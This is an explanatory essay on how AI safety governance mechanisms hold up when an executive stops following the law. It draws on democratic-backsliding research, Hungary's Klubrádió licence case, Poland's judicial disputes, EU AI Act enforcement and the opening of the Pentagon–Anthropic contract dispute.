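# AI safety governance when the executive does not follow the law: which mechanisms fail and which hold

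## What backsliding is, and what AI safety plans take for granted

AI safety governance is the body of laws, agencies, contracts and company promises through which people try to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. It focuses on frontier models, which are at or near the most capable yet built, and on the few companies that build them, known as frontier developers. Almost every plan gives some job to the executive branch, the part of government that carries out the law, which includes the president or prime minister, ministries and agencies, the police and the armed forces. Agencies have to grant or refuse licences, ministries have to honour their contracts, and officials have to obey judges who rule against them. Research on how elected governments weaken the limits on their own power gives a reason to ask which parts of a plan would still work if officials did none of these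 things.

### The rule of law and how it erodes

The rule of law means that law binds those who govern as well as those they govern. Kim Lane Scheppele, a scholar of law and sociology at Princeton, describes a similar idea in *Autocratic Legalism* (2018). She writes that a liberal constitution demands that all public power answer to binding legal checks, which keep leaders within legal limits and make them hand over office when majorities shift. The rule of law also concerns the everyday work of government, which must apply legal rules "without favoritism or retribution", as the law professor Rick Hasen put it in UCLA Law's *Legal Experts Say Rule of Law Has Hit Its Lowest Point*.

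Executive compliance is narrower. It means that the executive obeys statutes and court orders that go against it, in substance and on time. An agency that restores a firm's contract a year after a judge ordered it to, when the firm has already dismissed the staff who did the work, has complied formally but too late to help. Judges cannot enforce their orders by force, and researchers have studied separately why governments usually obey them anyway.

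People often use the term "democratic backsliding" but rarely analyse it, as Bermeo (2016) complained in *On Democratic Backsliding*. She defined it very broadly, as agents of the state weakening or removing any of the political institutions that sustain a democracy, so it covers the actions of generals as well as presidents. But she also showed that the dramatic forms had become rarer since the Cold War, while slower ones had spread. Most people who say "backsliding" today mean a slow form, in which an elected government gradually weakens the institutions that limit it and keep elections fair.

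Bermeo calls the central form of backsliding executive aggrandizement. An elected executive removes the checks on its power one at a time, each through a vote, a referendum or a lawful decree, so that the government can present the change as the people's wish. Turkey is her fullest example. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election decisively and passed more than five hundred laws in its first two years. A 2010 referendum let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law put the justice minister in charge of judicial appointments and discipline, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. Many media outlets belonged to holding companies that depended on government contracts, so journalists had to choose between speaking freely and keeping their jobs. More than eighty lost their jobs during the Gezi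 Park protests of 2013, without a censor having to order the dismissals. A frontier developer with large government contracts is in a similar position to those holding companies.

A coup is different from aggrandizement. In a classic coup, soldiers or other members of the state elite illegally oust the sitting executive. In a self-coup, an elected leader suspends the constitution outright and takes full power at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Bermeo counted five self-coups in democracies during the 1990s and only one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. Aggrandizement leaves the same person in office and the constitution in force. Because no single event marks the change, a company lawyer or a regulator has trouble knowing when the old assumptions have stopped holding.

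Scheppele uses the term "autocratic legalism" for a leader's use of formally valid laws and procedures to dismantle limits on the ruler. The first sign, in her account, is a concerted and sustained attack, in the name of an electoral mandate, on the bodies whose job is to check the leader. Hugo Chávez in Venezuela designed the rules for electing a constituent assembly so that 60 percent of the vote brought his party 95 percent of the seats. Other moves are much harder to interpret. When Erdoğan added judges to Turkey's Constitutional Court, he also gave it many more cases to hear, and his critics could not agree whether he was packing the court or adding judges to handle the work. Scheppele defines autocratic legalists by their aims and methods, whether or not they succeed, which lets observers raise the alarm early. But the diagnosis then depends on a judgement about motive, and honest people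 can disagree about that.

Political scientists call the roughest lawful form of ordinary politics constitutional hardball, which Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) describes as seeking advantage through actions that the formal rules allow but that break established norms. For example, Texas Republicans redrew the state's congressional districts outside the normal ten-year cycle in 2025, and California Democrats responded with a new map of their own. Vetoing a bill or canceling a predecessor's policy is milder. A useful test for telling ordinary politics from aggrandizement is whether a move weakens the other side's ability to respond to it. A policy that the next government can reverse after winning an election does not, so it is still ordinary politics. A change is aggrandizement if it makes the next election harder to win or disables the court that would have heard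 the complaint, and a series of such changes matters more than any one of them.

Some countries settle between democracy and dictatorship, in what Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way named competitive authoritarianism. Opposition parties campaign and occasionally win, but incumbents abuse state power so heavily that elections are unfair. Courts and legislatures still function but have little power to stop the government. A frontier AI developer in such a country could still file a lawsuit, and might even win.

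### How far the United States has moved

Most of the recent AI cases come from the United States, and people disagree about whether that country is backsliding. The starkest figures come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that scores 179 countries on scales from 0 to 1. Its Liberal Democracy Index combines the quality of elections with checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law. The American score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, about three times the next-largest fall of any country that year. Of the 25,464 yearly country scores since 1789, only 36 show a bigger drop from the year before, and the biggest was in the Netherlands in 1940. V-Dem's uncertainty range for the 2025 score is 0.51 to 0.62, so even the upper end is far below the 2024 estimate.

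Country experts, typically five or more for each indicator, answer specific questions about, for example, press censorship or the impartiality of officials, and a statistical model combines their answers. American scores fell mainly on oversight of the executive, the rule of law and freedom of expression. Election scores hardly changed, but the experts rescore the election questions only in election years.

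In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) used the same data to conclude that the United States had lost its standing as a liberal democracy for the first time in over fifty years, and that Congress's checks on the president had weakened by a third within one year. They also found that democracy for the average world citizen had fallen back to its 1978 level. V-Dem's steering committee, however, observed that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015. The last two findings can both be true because the average for world citizens weights countries by population, so a few very populous countries largely determine it.

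In KUOW's *Trump is dismantling democracy at unprecedented speed, global report finds*, White House spokeswoman Olivia Wales called V-Dem "irrelevant" and "blatantly biased" and described President Trump as a champion of freedom and democracy. A Pew Research Center comparison of three indices shows that all three declined, but V-Dem's fell by far the most. In the year when V-Dem's score fell by about a quarter, the score from Freedom House, an American advocacy and research group, fell from 84 to 81 out of 100, and the Economist Intelligence Unit's fell from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10.

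Bright Line Watch, a group of academics who monitor American democracy by survey, asks political scientists to rate it out of 100. The average rating was 67 in November 2024, fell to 53 by April 2025 and was back up to 60 in July 2026, when 568 experts replied. That is close to the ratings the experts had recently given Mexico (60) and Poland (63), and well below Canada's 88. When asked which description best fit the United States, 55 percent chose free and fair elections with only moderate checks on those in power, and 41 percent chose unfair, tilted elections with weak checks, which is roughly competitive authoritarianism. Still, 82 percent were confident that the national count in the 2026 congressional elections would be accurate. Bright Line Watch adjusts some of its experts' forecasts because, it says, they have been too pessimistic in the past.

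In a companion survey in February and March 2026, federal judges, elite lawyers and law professors said the rule of law was at its lowest in at least a decade, according to Dartmouth's *Legal Experts Say Rule of Law Has Hit a 10-Year Low* (2026). This was the first joint survey of these groups, so the comparison with earlier years presumably relies on respondents' memories, which shift over time. In Bright Line Watch's public survey, for example, Democrats rated the democracy of 2024 at 52 in hindsight, but they had rated it 62 at the time.

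All of these numbers are expert opinions. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) counted only things that need little judgement and found little global decline. Ruling parties have kept losing elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s, and the winners' vote shares have, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of a term and could not lawfully run again 234 times. In 60 of those cases the leader made a serious attempt to get around the limit, always in an authoritarian or hybrid regime, and such attempts showed no upward trend. More journalists were jailed, but fewer died for their work. Little and Meng suggest that, after years of alarming news coverage, experts may have started to rate the same conduct more harshly. Their claim concerns the global average, and they name Hungary and Venezuela as countries that have backslid.

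V-Dem's scholars replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024). They argue that counting election results misses the institutions that modern leaders attack, such as courts, the press and civic groups, and that supposedly objective data also involve plenty of judgement. As safeguards, V-Dem asks its experts narrow questions, and its model gives less weight to an expert who diverges from the rest. The scholars concede that the model probably could not correct for experts all becoming stricter at the same time.

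*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) later used an experiment to test whether pessimism about democracy worldwide makes experts rate their own countries lower. It surveyed 334 V-Dem experts and asked a random half about the state of democracy worldwide before asking about their own country. That half rated their own countries' trends 0.04 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, though the same prompt did make them significantly more pessimistic about local restaurants. This is decent evidence against a large bias but weaker evidence against a small one, because changing the order of two questions is a mild intervention and 88 percent of these experts already believed that world democracy had declined.

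In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, their reply to critics, Little and Meng noted that nobody had disputed the finding about elections, and asked why leaders who have supposedly weakened everyone's rights are not staying in office longer. Nobody has answered that question well yet, but it matters less for AI policy than for political science. Little and Meng's main data on limits to executive power record whether a constitution contains term limits, succession rules and a procedure for dismissing the leader. An agency that fails to act on a court order for six months changes none of those. AI safety planners need to know whether officials will do a particular thing on a particular day when they would rather not, and no national score, expert or objective, settles that. The sensible approach is to suppose that compliance fails at a given point and work out what else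 fails with it.

### What each kind of plan needs from officials

Proposals for governing frontier AI fall into five main kinds, and each of them depends on an identifiable official act.

| Kind of plan | How it works | The official act it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing of frontier models | A developer may train or release a powerful model only with a permit | An agency grants or refuses permits on safety grounds alone, and stops those who go without |
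| An expert regulator | A standing body of specialists writes and updates safety standards | The president or minister appoints competent people and leaves them in post when their findings are unwelcome |
| Company commitments and contracts | A developer promises limits on use, or writes them into its terms of sale | The government, as a customer, keeps to the terms and does not punish the firm for insisting on them |
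| Transparency laws | Developers publish safety plans and report incidents | An agency or attorney general reads the reports and sues over false or missing ones |
| Liability | People whom a model has harmed sue for damages | Courts hear the claim, and officers of the state enforce the judgment |

Licensing depends most on the executive. Markus Anderljung and co-authors set out the best-known version of the idea in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They called for safety standards, registration and reporting to show officials what developers were building, and a way to enforce compliance, such as a licence or a supervisory authority with enforcement powers. Much of the paper is about how a government could learn enough to regulate well, but a well-informed government can still regulate in bad faith. It could use its power to stop dangerous releases against a company whose chief executive has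 annoyed the president, and nothing in the form of a licence prevents this.

The expert regulator is supposed to make that separation. Its usual safeguard is removal protection, a rule that an official can be fired only for a stated cause such as neglect of duty. The US Supreme Court struck down that protection for the heads of independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter* in 2026. A company can write its own terms into a contract, but a government customer can also put pressure on the company outside the contract. In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in a dispute over limits on use.

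Transparency laws and liability depend less on the executive. A published report stays public even if an agency dislikes it, and an injured person can go to court without a minister's permission. Both still need a basis in statute or common law, which a government can lawfully try to remove. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for national AI legislation. According to *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026), it urged Congress to override state AI laws, shield developers from liability and avoid creating a new regulator. Those proposals go against three of the five kinds of plan. MacCleery, a consumer advocate, calls the framework a power grab. The opposing argument is that fifty sets of rules create uncertainty for firms and slow down a technology in which the country is competing with China. Either way, asking Congress to pass a law is a legitimate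 way for a government to seek these changes.

Few proposals make explicit what kind of state they assume, but *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) does. It proposes treating certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises, and spreading power among the four through federalism and checks and balances. The scheme relies on the institutions of liberal-democratic states with market economies, since its mechanisms "presuppose a governance structure capable of distributing power", and the paper leaves authoritarian systems to a separate inquiry. It is useful that the paper states this assumption, but its division omits countries in between, where the courts sit and the federal structure exists, but a given check may or may not work in a given year. AI safety plans have to account for those countries too.

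### Four levels of executive conduct

An executive can depart from the law in very different ways, and a mechanism that holds under one can fail under another, so it helps to separate four levels of noncompliance.

The mildest case is hostile but lawful use of discretion. Officials who dislike a safety rule can enforce it lazily, staff the agency with people who share their dislike, or cut its budget request. Voters may have elected them to do so. The government's defenders also argue on principle that presidential control of the agencies is itself democratic, because a president, unlike an agency scientist, answers to the electorate.

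Retaliation is the use of a government power against a person or firm because of what they said or refused to do. Governments usually have the authority to cancel contracts, open investigations and refuse permits. The motive is what makes the act wrongful, so retaliation is easy to suspect but hard to prove. Aziz Huq, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Chicago, gave Gultasli an American example in *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding*. He said that federal prosecutors, whom the president can fire, have come under immense pressure to bring cases against people he regards as opponents. Huq describes the wider pattern as erosion "under the cover of law".

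Evasion occurs when a government claims to obey a court ruling but delays, reads the order as narrowly as it can, or reaches the same result by other means. It can be hard to distinguish from lawful discretion. When the Supreme Court ruled against President Trump's tariffs in February 2026, he imposed a new 10 percent global tariff under a different legal provision. Nord and colleagues count this as circumventing the court. They may be right, but Congress has passed more than one tariff statute, and a government that fully accepted the ruling might also have used another.

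Open defiance is the outright refusal to obey. A developer will probably face retaliation or evasion instead, even though defiance is what people picture when they imagine the rule of law failing. An executive that can get its way by those other means has little reason to risk the political damage of openly refusing a judge. The levels also need not occur in order. A government can retaliate against one firm while fully obeying a court order won by another.

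### Four questions for any mechanism

Whatever the mechanism and the level of conduct, the same four questions bring out where it would break:

1. Which official act does the mechanism need?
2. What happens if officials withhold that act, or turn the power behind it against a firm?
3. Who else can act, and with what power?
4. What does a firm lose by resisting?

The third question is whether there is a fallback path, meaning a way for someone outside the executive to enforce a rule when the executive does not. A state attorney general, a private plaintiff or a foreign regulator may provide one. The fourth question is included because a right gives companies very little protection if using it would ruin them.

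President Biden's October 2023 order on AI is an easy first test. It told developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the federal government. The official act it needed was for the sitting president to keep it in force. President Trump revoked it with one signature on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as his party's platform had promised. This was an ordinary, lawful use of discretion. He had no court order to evade and no firm to punish, and the revocation ended the federal government's main AI safety policy.

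There was hardly any fallback. No act of Congress required the reports, so a judge had nothing to enforce. MacCleery thought the policy was a decent start but describes it as "written in sand". MacCleery argues that it did some harm, because it used up the time and political capital that a statute would have needed and gave Congress an excuse to write reports instead of passing a law. The firms had nothing to resist, because the revocation removed a duty. A developer could keep sending the government its test results even if its competitors stopped.

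## Hungary and Poland: a withheld licence, captured courts and enforcement from outside

President Biden's AI order had almost no fallback when his successor revoked it. The European Union has a stronger fallback against its member governments. Its executive arm, the European Commission, can sue a member state before the Court of Justice in Luxembourg and controls payments that some governments badly need. Hungary and Poland both resisted this outside enforcement for years. Neither dispute involved AI, but a broadcaster that needs a licence is in much the same position as an AI developer that needs one, and the Commission now also enforces much of the EU's AI law.

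### How Klubrádió lost its frequency

Klubrádió is a Hungarian commercial radio station whose guests often criticized Viktor Orbán, prime minister from 2010 to 2026. It began broadcasting in 1999. In 2014 it signed a seven-year contract with the Media Council, which allocates radio frequencies in Hungary, to use 92.9 MHz in Budapest. The station could apply to renew the contract for another five years.

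The council has strong formal protections. Parliament elects its president and four members for nine years by a two-thirds vote, according to *The Media Council*, a page by NMHH, the media authority to which the council belongs. Long terms should protect members who displease the government, and a two-thirds vote normally forces the governing party to bargain with the opposition. But Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its ally held two-thirds of the seats for most of his time in office. Mérték Media Monitor's *Fidesz does not allow any opposition nominees to join the Media Council* (2019) reports that the council had had no opposition delegate since 2010. When the council's term ended in 2019, the governing majority on the nominating committee rejected every opposition candidate. The news site Index (2019) reported that the new members included a former Fidesz member of the European Parliament and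 a former communications director of the party. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, has observed that safeguards of this kind stop working when one coalition holds two-thirds of the seats.

Fidesz also benefited from the timing of appointments. The prime minister nominates the head of the media authority. In October 2021 the incumbent resigned with less than a year of her term left, and Daily News Hungary's *Parliament elects Koltay new head of media authority NMHH* reports that Orbán's nominee then received a new nine-year term. If the opposition had won the general election in April 2022, the new government would have inherited him.

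On 8 September 2020 the Media Council refused to renew Klubrádió's contract. The station had twice failed to meet a monthly duty to report data on its broadcasting quotas, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Failure of a Member State to fulfil its obligations* (2026). *Rejection of Klubrádió’s frequency license renewal application ruled unlawful* (Sorbán, 2026) also mentions an unauthorized network connection in 2014. Courthouse News reported that Klubrádió had already paid fines for its infractions. Under the media law, however, any repeated infringement automatically ruled out renewal, even if it was minor.

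The council put the frequency out to tender and Klubrádió bid for it. The station went off the air in February 2021, before the council had decided, and the media law barred stations in its position from applying for a temporary licence. In March the council declared the bid invalid. One of the errors it cited was a five-minute discrepancy in a programme's stated length, according to EMR's *Recent Rulings from the CJEU and the ECtHR Impacting Media Services* (2026). It also objected that the station had had a negative net worth for five years, although the call for tenders had no net worth requirement.

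Hungary's supreme court, the Curia, found in September 2021 that the authority had acted lawfully, because the Media Council had no discretion once a statutory ground for exclusion existed. The Constitutional Court rejected Klubrádió's complaint in February 2022. The government's position had some basis, since the station had broken the reporting rules, the statute prescribed the consequence, and the station was free to bid again. A judge could have reached the Curia's result from the statute's text alone, without pressure from Orbán, which makes the case a good example of autocratic legalism.

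The European Commission took up the case in 2021 and decided to sue in July 2022. In April 2025 the Court's advocate general, who gives an opinion before the judges decide, sided with the Commission (MLex, *Hungary illegally denied radio frequency's renewal, EU court opinion says*, 2025). The Court upheld most of the Commission's complaints on 26 February 2026 in case C-92/23. It held that automatic refusal was disproportionate because it applied even to minor, formal breaches that the regulator had already punished and the station had put right. Rejecting the bid was also disproportionate, because correcting the programme schedule would not have changed the bid's substance. The council had also decided on the renewal long after a six-week deadline and started the tender too late. The Court found that the refusal, the tender and the media law together violated freedom of expression.

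The ruling came nearly five and a half years after the refusal. A five-year renewal from 2021 would have expired in February 2026, the month of the judgment. The council refused the renewal two years before ChatGPT was released, so an AI developer with a similar complaint could have won its case after the model in dispute had gone out of use.

### Why refusing a renewal is easier than a ban

Hungary refused to renew Klubrádió's licence but never banned the station, which still broadcasts online. If a judge suspends a ban, the firm can carry on as before. Suspending a refusal to renew helps much less, because the old licence still expires. The firm then needs someone to grant it a new licence, or at least a temporary one, and Hungarian law had ruled out a temporary licence.

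A rigid rule did as much damage here as vague criteria. The renewal rule left the council no choice, but that did not rule out favouritism, because a station that files a report every month for seven years has 84 chances to get one wrong, and the regulator decides which lapses to pursue. The tender rules were looser. The council could ask whether a bidder would provide a stable and predictable service, and it interpreted this as including a financial test that the bidders had never seen. The authority describes media pluralism and diversity as the main criterion for judging bids, and a regulator could use that to justify almost any choice between two stations.

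Visegrad Insight's *Orbán Lost Licence to Silence Hungarian Media* (2026) treats it as evident that the council was trying to silence a critical outlet. The Court could find a violation without ruling on motive, because the penalty was disproportionate to the breach, which is much easier to prove. An AI licensing law could adopt the same test and also keep the old licence in force until a court has ruled on a refusal to renew it. Without such a rule, a government that had to approve every new AI model would have the same power over a developer at each release as the council had over the outlet.

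A broadcaster that doesn't depend on a Hungarian licence is harder for Hungarian authorities to penalise. *Az Európai Bizottság nem engedte, hogy az NMHH közvetlenül léphessen fel* (Molnár, 2026) describes how the Hungarian media authority tried to fine RTL, which is registered in Luxembourg, 1.05 million forints (roughly €3,000). The authority needed the European Commission's approval to act directly against a company registered in another member state, and the Commission refused.

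### Poland's courts and the daily fine

Hungary's courts applied a law that the governing party had written, whereas Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) set out to change the courts themselves after it came to power in 2015. A law of December 2017 let the lower house of parliament, instead of judges, choose the fifteen judges on the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates new judges. PiS also lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges, which would have removed many of them at once, and set up a disciplinary chamber in the Supreme Court. It argued that the judges had become a closed caste that answered to nobody, and that politicians help to choose judges in other democracies, including Germany. That argument is reasonable for appointments, but it doesn't apply to the disciplinary chamber, which could punish judges for the content of their rulings (Euronews, 2025).

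Outside enforcement worked quickly on the judges' retirement age. The Commission sued in October 2018, the Court of Justice took only weeks to order Poland to suspend the change, and the judges were back at work by the end of the year. Klubrádió never got such an interim order.

The disciplinary chamber took much longer. In December 2019 Poland passed further amendments, which, according to Polskie Radio's *EU’s top court cuts Poland’s daily fine in half amid judiciary dispute*, the Commission accused of stopping Polish courts from examining whether judges met the EU's requirements of independence. The Court of Justice of the EU's *The 2019 reform of the Polish judicial system* (2025) gives the later steps:

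- On 1 April 2021 the Commission sued.
- On 14 July 2021 the Court ordered Poland to suspend the disputed rules while the case went on. Poland did not.
- On 27 October 2021 the Court imposed a penalty of €1 million a day, which began to run on 3 November.
- On 15 July 2022 a new Polish law that abolished the disciplinary chamber came into force.
- On 21 April 2023 the Court halved the penalty to €500,000 a day, because the new law went a long way towards compliance but not all the way.
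- On 5 June 2023 the Court gave its final judgment against Poland, and the penalty stopped.

At those rates the total comes to about €556 million before interest. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from sums the EU owed Poland, which required no action by any Polish official. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had declared the penalty unconstitutional, but the EU's General Court held in February 2025 that this ruling did not affect the debt. It also rejected Poland's request for a retroactive discount for the months between the new law and the reduction. The disputed deductions covered 15 July 2022 to 4 June 2023 and came to about €320 million, including interest.

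Poland abolished the chamber less than nine months after the fine began, but how much the fine contributed is unclear. In June 2022 the EU also approved a plan to pay Poland about €35 billion in grants and loans from its pandemic recovery fund, on condition that it abolish the chamber and meet other milestones. That sum equals nearly a century of fines at €1 million a day, so the government had good reason to care more about the recovery money. It kept the new way of choosing judges, which was the part of its reform that mattered most in the long run.

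### The money withheld from Hungary

The EU relied on withholding money from Hungary in advance, under several separate rules. In December 2022 the member states suspended about €6.3 billion in regional funding because of corruption risks and weak public procurement. The Commission also refused to pay out recovery money until Hungary had met 27 milestones, and it blocked much larger regional funds over judicial independence and other rights. Orbán's government called this political blackmail. The complaint had some basis, because the conditions covered matters that member states usually decide for themselves, but Hungary had agreed to the treaties and budget rules behind them.

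Unlike a fine for disobeying a particular order, withheld money gives a government something to bargain for. Hungary passed a judicial reform in 2023 that strengthened the judges' own council, and that December the Commission made about €10.2 billion available again, the day before a summit at which the EU needed Orbán not to block membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said Hungary had met the conditions, but the European Parliament disagreed and sued the Commission over the decision. Whoever is right, the timing suggests that outside enforcement is weakened when the Commission needs cooperation from the governments it polices.

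Hungary changed the rules that the conditions named. None of the conditions concerned the Media Council, which kept its members and powers until voters removed Orbán. The conditions also did not stop Fidesz from making long-term appointments to other posts. In 2025 parliament elected Péter Polt, the chief prosecutor and a former Fidesz member, to the Constitutional Court for twelve years, and then made him its president by 134 votes to 13, according to Portfolio's *Hungarian MPs elect new Constitutional Court President, Prosecutor General* (2025).

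### After the elections

PiS lost power in December 2023. In February 2024 the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion, based on the new government's plans and first steps. Repairing the courts has gone much more slowly. Parliament passed a bill to let judges choose their own representatives on the judicial council again, but instead of signing it, President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, sent it to the Constitutional Tribunal, whose judges PiS majorities had elected. Karol Nawrocki, who succeeded Duda in August 2025, also won office with PiS's support.

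More than two thousand judges were appointed through the changed council. Removing them all would cast doubt on a vast number of rulings in ordinary divorce and debt cases, but leaving them in place would reward the way they were appointed. The Constitutional Tribunal is an even more awkward problem. In March 2024 the new government stopped publishing the Tribunal's judgments because, it said, some members held their seats unlawfully. The government may well be right about the seats, but by deciding for itself which rulings count, it is doing one of the things its predecessor's critics complained about, and a future government could cite the precedent.

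The new government also inherited the €320 million fine. It blamed its predecessor but planned to appeal against the ruling, as Notes from Poland's *EU court upholds a €320m rule-of-law fine issued against Poland* (2025) reported. According to Agence Europe's *Turów mine*, the Court of Justice dismissed another Polish appeal in January 2026, over €68.5 million in fines collected in the same way in a dispute about the mine. The state pays such fines, so the politicians responsible may be in opposition by the time the litigation ends.

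Hungary's new leaders moved faster. Péter Magyar won the April 2026 election after Viktor Orbán's sixteen years in power and promised a new media law, according to *Hungarian Election Winner Magyar Pledges to Suspend State Media, Ensure Press Freedom* (Central News Agency, 2026). The law was in force by 27 June. It ended the terms of all Media Council members at once and requires open competitions for their successors, according to *Comprehensive structural reform of public service broadcasting* (Sorbán, 2026). The law also divides a new board for public media equally among nominees of the governing party, the opposition and professional organizations.

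Nine-year terms were meant to protect independent regulators but ended up protecting Fidesz's regulators, until parliament removed them from office with one statute. The next majority could remove better regulators the same way. László Majtényi, a former data protection commissioner who welcomed the change of government, warned in Klubrádió's *Majtényi* that the new law could still let politicians influence the media in unlucky circumstances.

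Klubrádió still does not have its frequency back. The EU judgment obliges Hungary to end the violation but, as Sorbán explains, does not automatically return the frequency. The station can ask Hungarian courts for a retrial and claim damages, and the Commission can sue again for financial penalties if Hungary does not comply. In June, four months after the judgment, nothing had been done about the frequency (Arató, *Brüsszel figyeli, hogyan tesz eleget a magyar kormány*). In October the Media Council's new president, Gábor Polyák, apologized to the station and announced a new tender that it may enter (Molnár 2026, *Polyák Gábor bocsánatot kért a Klubrádiótól*). Polyák argues that the judgment does not entitle Klubrádió to the frequency or to win a tender. The station's chairman replies that Hungary will have failed to carry out the judgment if the station loses, even in a fair tender.

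Both positions are defensible. Handing over the frequency would be unfair to other stations that might want it, while a tender makes the victim compete again for what the state unlawfully took from it. After nearly six years, even a regulator that admits the wrong and wants to obey cannot undo it without being unfair to someone.

### Who enforces the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides enforcement between the Commission and national authorities. Marcelin (2026) calls this a hybrid model in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. The division is important if a national government is backsliding. The Commission acts through its AI Office, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, widened the office's powers.

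| What the Act covers | Who enforces it | What an uncooperative government could do |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including frontier models | The AI Office alone | Very little |
| Systems that a model's own developer builds on it, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines | The AI Office, with exceptions | Delay inspections on its territory |
| Most other high-risk systems, such as a hiring tool built on another company's model | National authorities | Enforce selectively, or not at all |
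| AI provided by police and border authorities, and AI used in the administration of justice | National authorities | Decline to check its own conduct |

Frontier developers deal mainly with the European Commission, because Article 88 of the EU AI Act gives it exclusive powers to enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). The Commission can evaluate a model, appoint outside experts to do so and request access to the model, including its source code. The Act does not require national approval to release a model, so a Hungarian or Polish minister cannot block a release by withholding a permit.

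The European Commission's *Article 75* page describes the limits of this exclusive control over AI systems. National authorities still supervise systems used in critical infrastructure, those built into regulated products such as medical devices, and some provided by banks, police and border agencies. They also supervise most organizations that use AI made by someone else. The Act exempts military and national security uses, so a government that wanted to use AI to watch its opponents could try to classify the surveillance as national security.

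Article 70 requires national authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias" and to have adequate money and staff. Governments report to the Commission on those resources every two years. But the text on the European Commission's *Article 70* page has no rules on who appoints an authority's leaders or when a government may dismiss them. Hungary's experience suggests that the wording alone will achieve little. The EU's audiovisual directive also requires independent media regulators and obliges states to set out in law the conditions for appointing and dismissing their heads, yet the Media and Journalism Research Center (2025) found that Fidesz fully controlled appointments to Hungary's media authority, which was independent on paper.

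A captured AI authority could therefore repeat the Klubrádió method on a smaller company. High-risk systems carry documentation and record-keeping duties, and a hostile official could look for errors in one firm's files while ignoring worse ones at a competitor with friends in the government. The firm could sue, but it would start in national courts. Since Article 70 has no detailed rules on appointments, the Commission would find it harder to prove a violation before the damage was done.

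The AI Office still depends partly on national officials. It can enter business premises and copy records when inspecting the systems it supervises, but if a company obstructs an inspection, the national authority must help, where appropriate by calling in the police. Some countries also require a judge's permission. Under the amendment, that judge can check only whether the planned measures are arbitrary or excessive, and only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision. A government could still send the police late, and a captured court could take weeks to answer a question that it must by law answer promptly.

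The office also has powers it can use without police help. It can demand information in writing and impose periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day of delay. If a company refused to pay, the Commission would need a national court's help to seize its assets, but it could go to a court in any member state where the company had assets. Complaints don't have to pass through a national authority either. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build on a model report its provider directly, and PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes another channel that accepts anonymous reports from people who work with the providers.

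The Commission can already enforce its part of the Act, but the part that depends most on national governments does not apply yet. Duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the website artificialintelligenceact.eu. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which cover areas such as employment and law enforcement, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

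National governments helped cause the delay. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that a week before the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, most member states were behind schedule. The amending regulation gives the late arrival of those authorities as one reason for the postponement, along with missing technical standards. This was probably ordinary slowness, since so many countries were late. But a government that wanted to weaken the Act could easily delay on purpose without standing out, and the new dates apply to everyone.

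### When another government presses the enforcer

A single member state has little influence over the AI Office, but a powerful government outside the EU might have more. Most of the leading developers that the office supervises are American. In 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory towards American technology companies. That December the US State Department banned five Europeans from entering the country: Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had overseen the bloc's law on online platforms, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. The administration says European regulators censor Americans and single out successful American firms. European officials answer that the rules apply to any company that sells in Europe.

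The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates the EU's trade agreements, so the institution facing a tariff threat is the same one that decides whether to fine an American developer. The office can also drop a case by giving it low priority, which doesn't require anyone to defy a court. If it did, a willing national regulator could ask it to act but could not enforce the rules on models itself, because only the Commission has that power.

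## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Even without a regulator, a developer can try to limit what a government does with its models by writing the limits into the contract. Anthropic did this with the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. In early 2026 the Department demanded that the company give up its last two limits. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to shut it out of all federal work and a good deal of private business. Two federal courts have since ruled on largely the same events. A judge in San Francisco held that officials had punished the company for its speech, while an appeals court in Washington held that the Pentagon had lawfully excluded a risky supplier.

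### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial policy. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a human decision.

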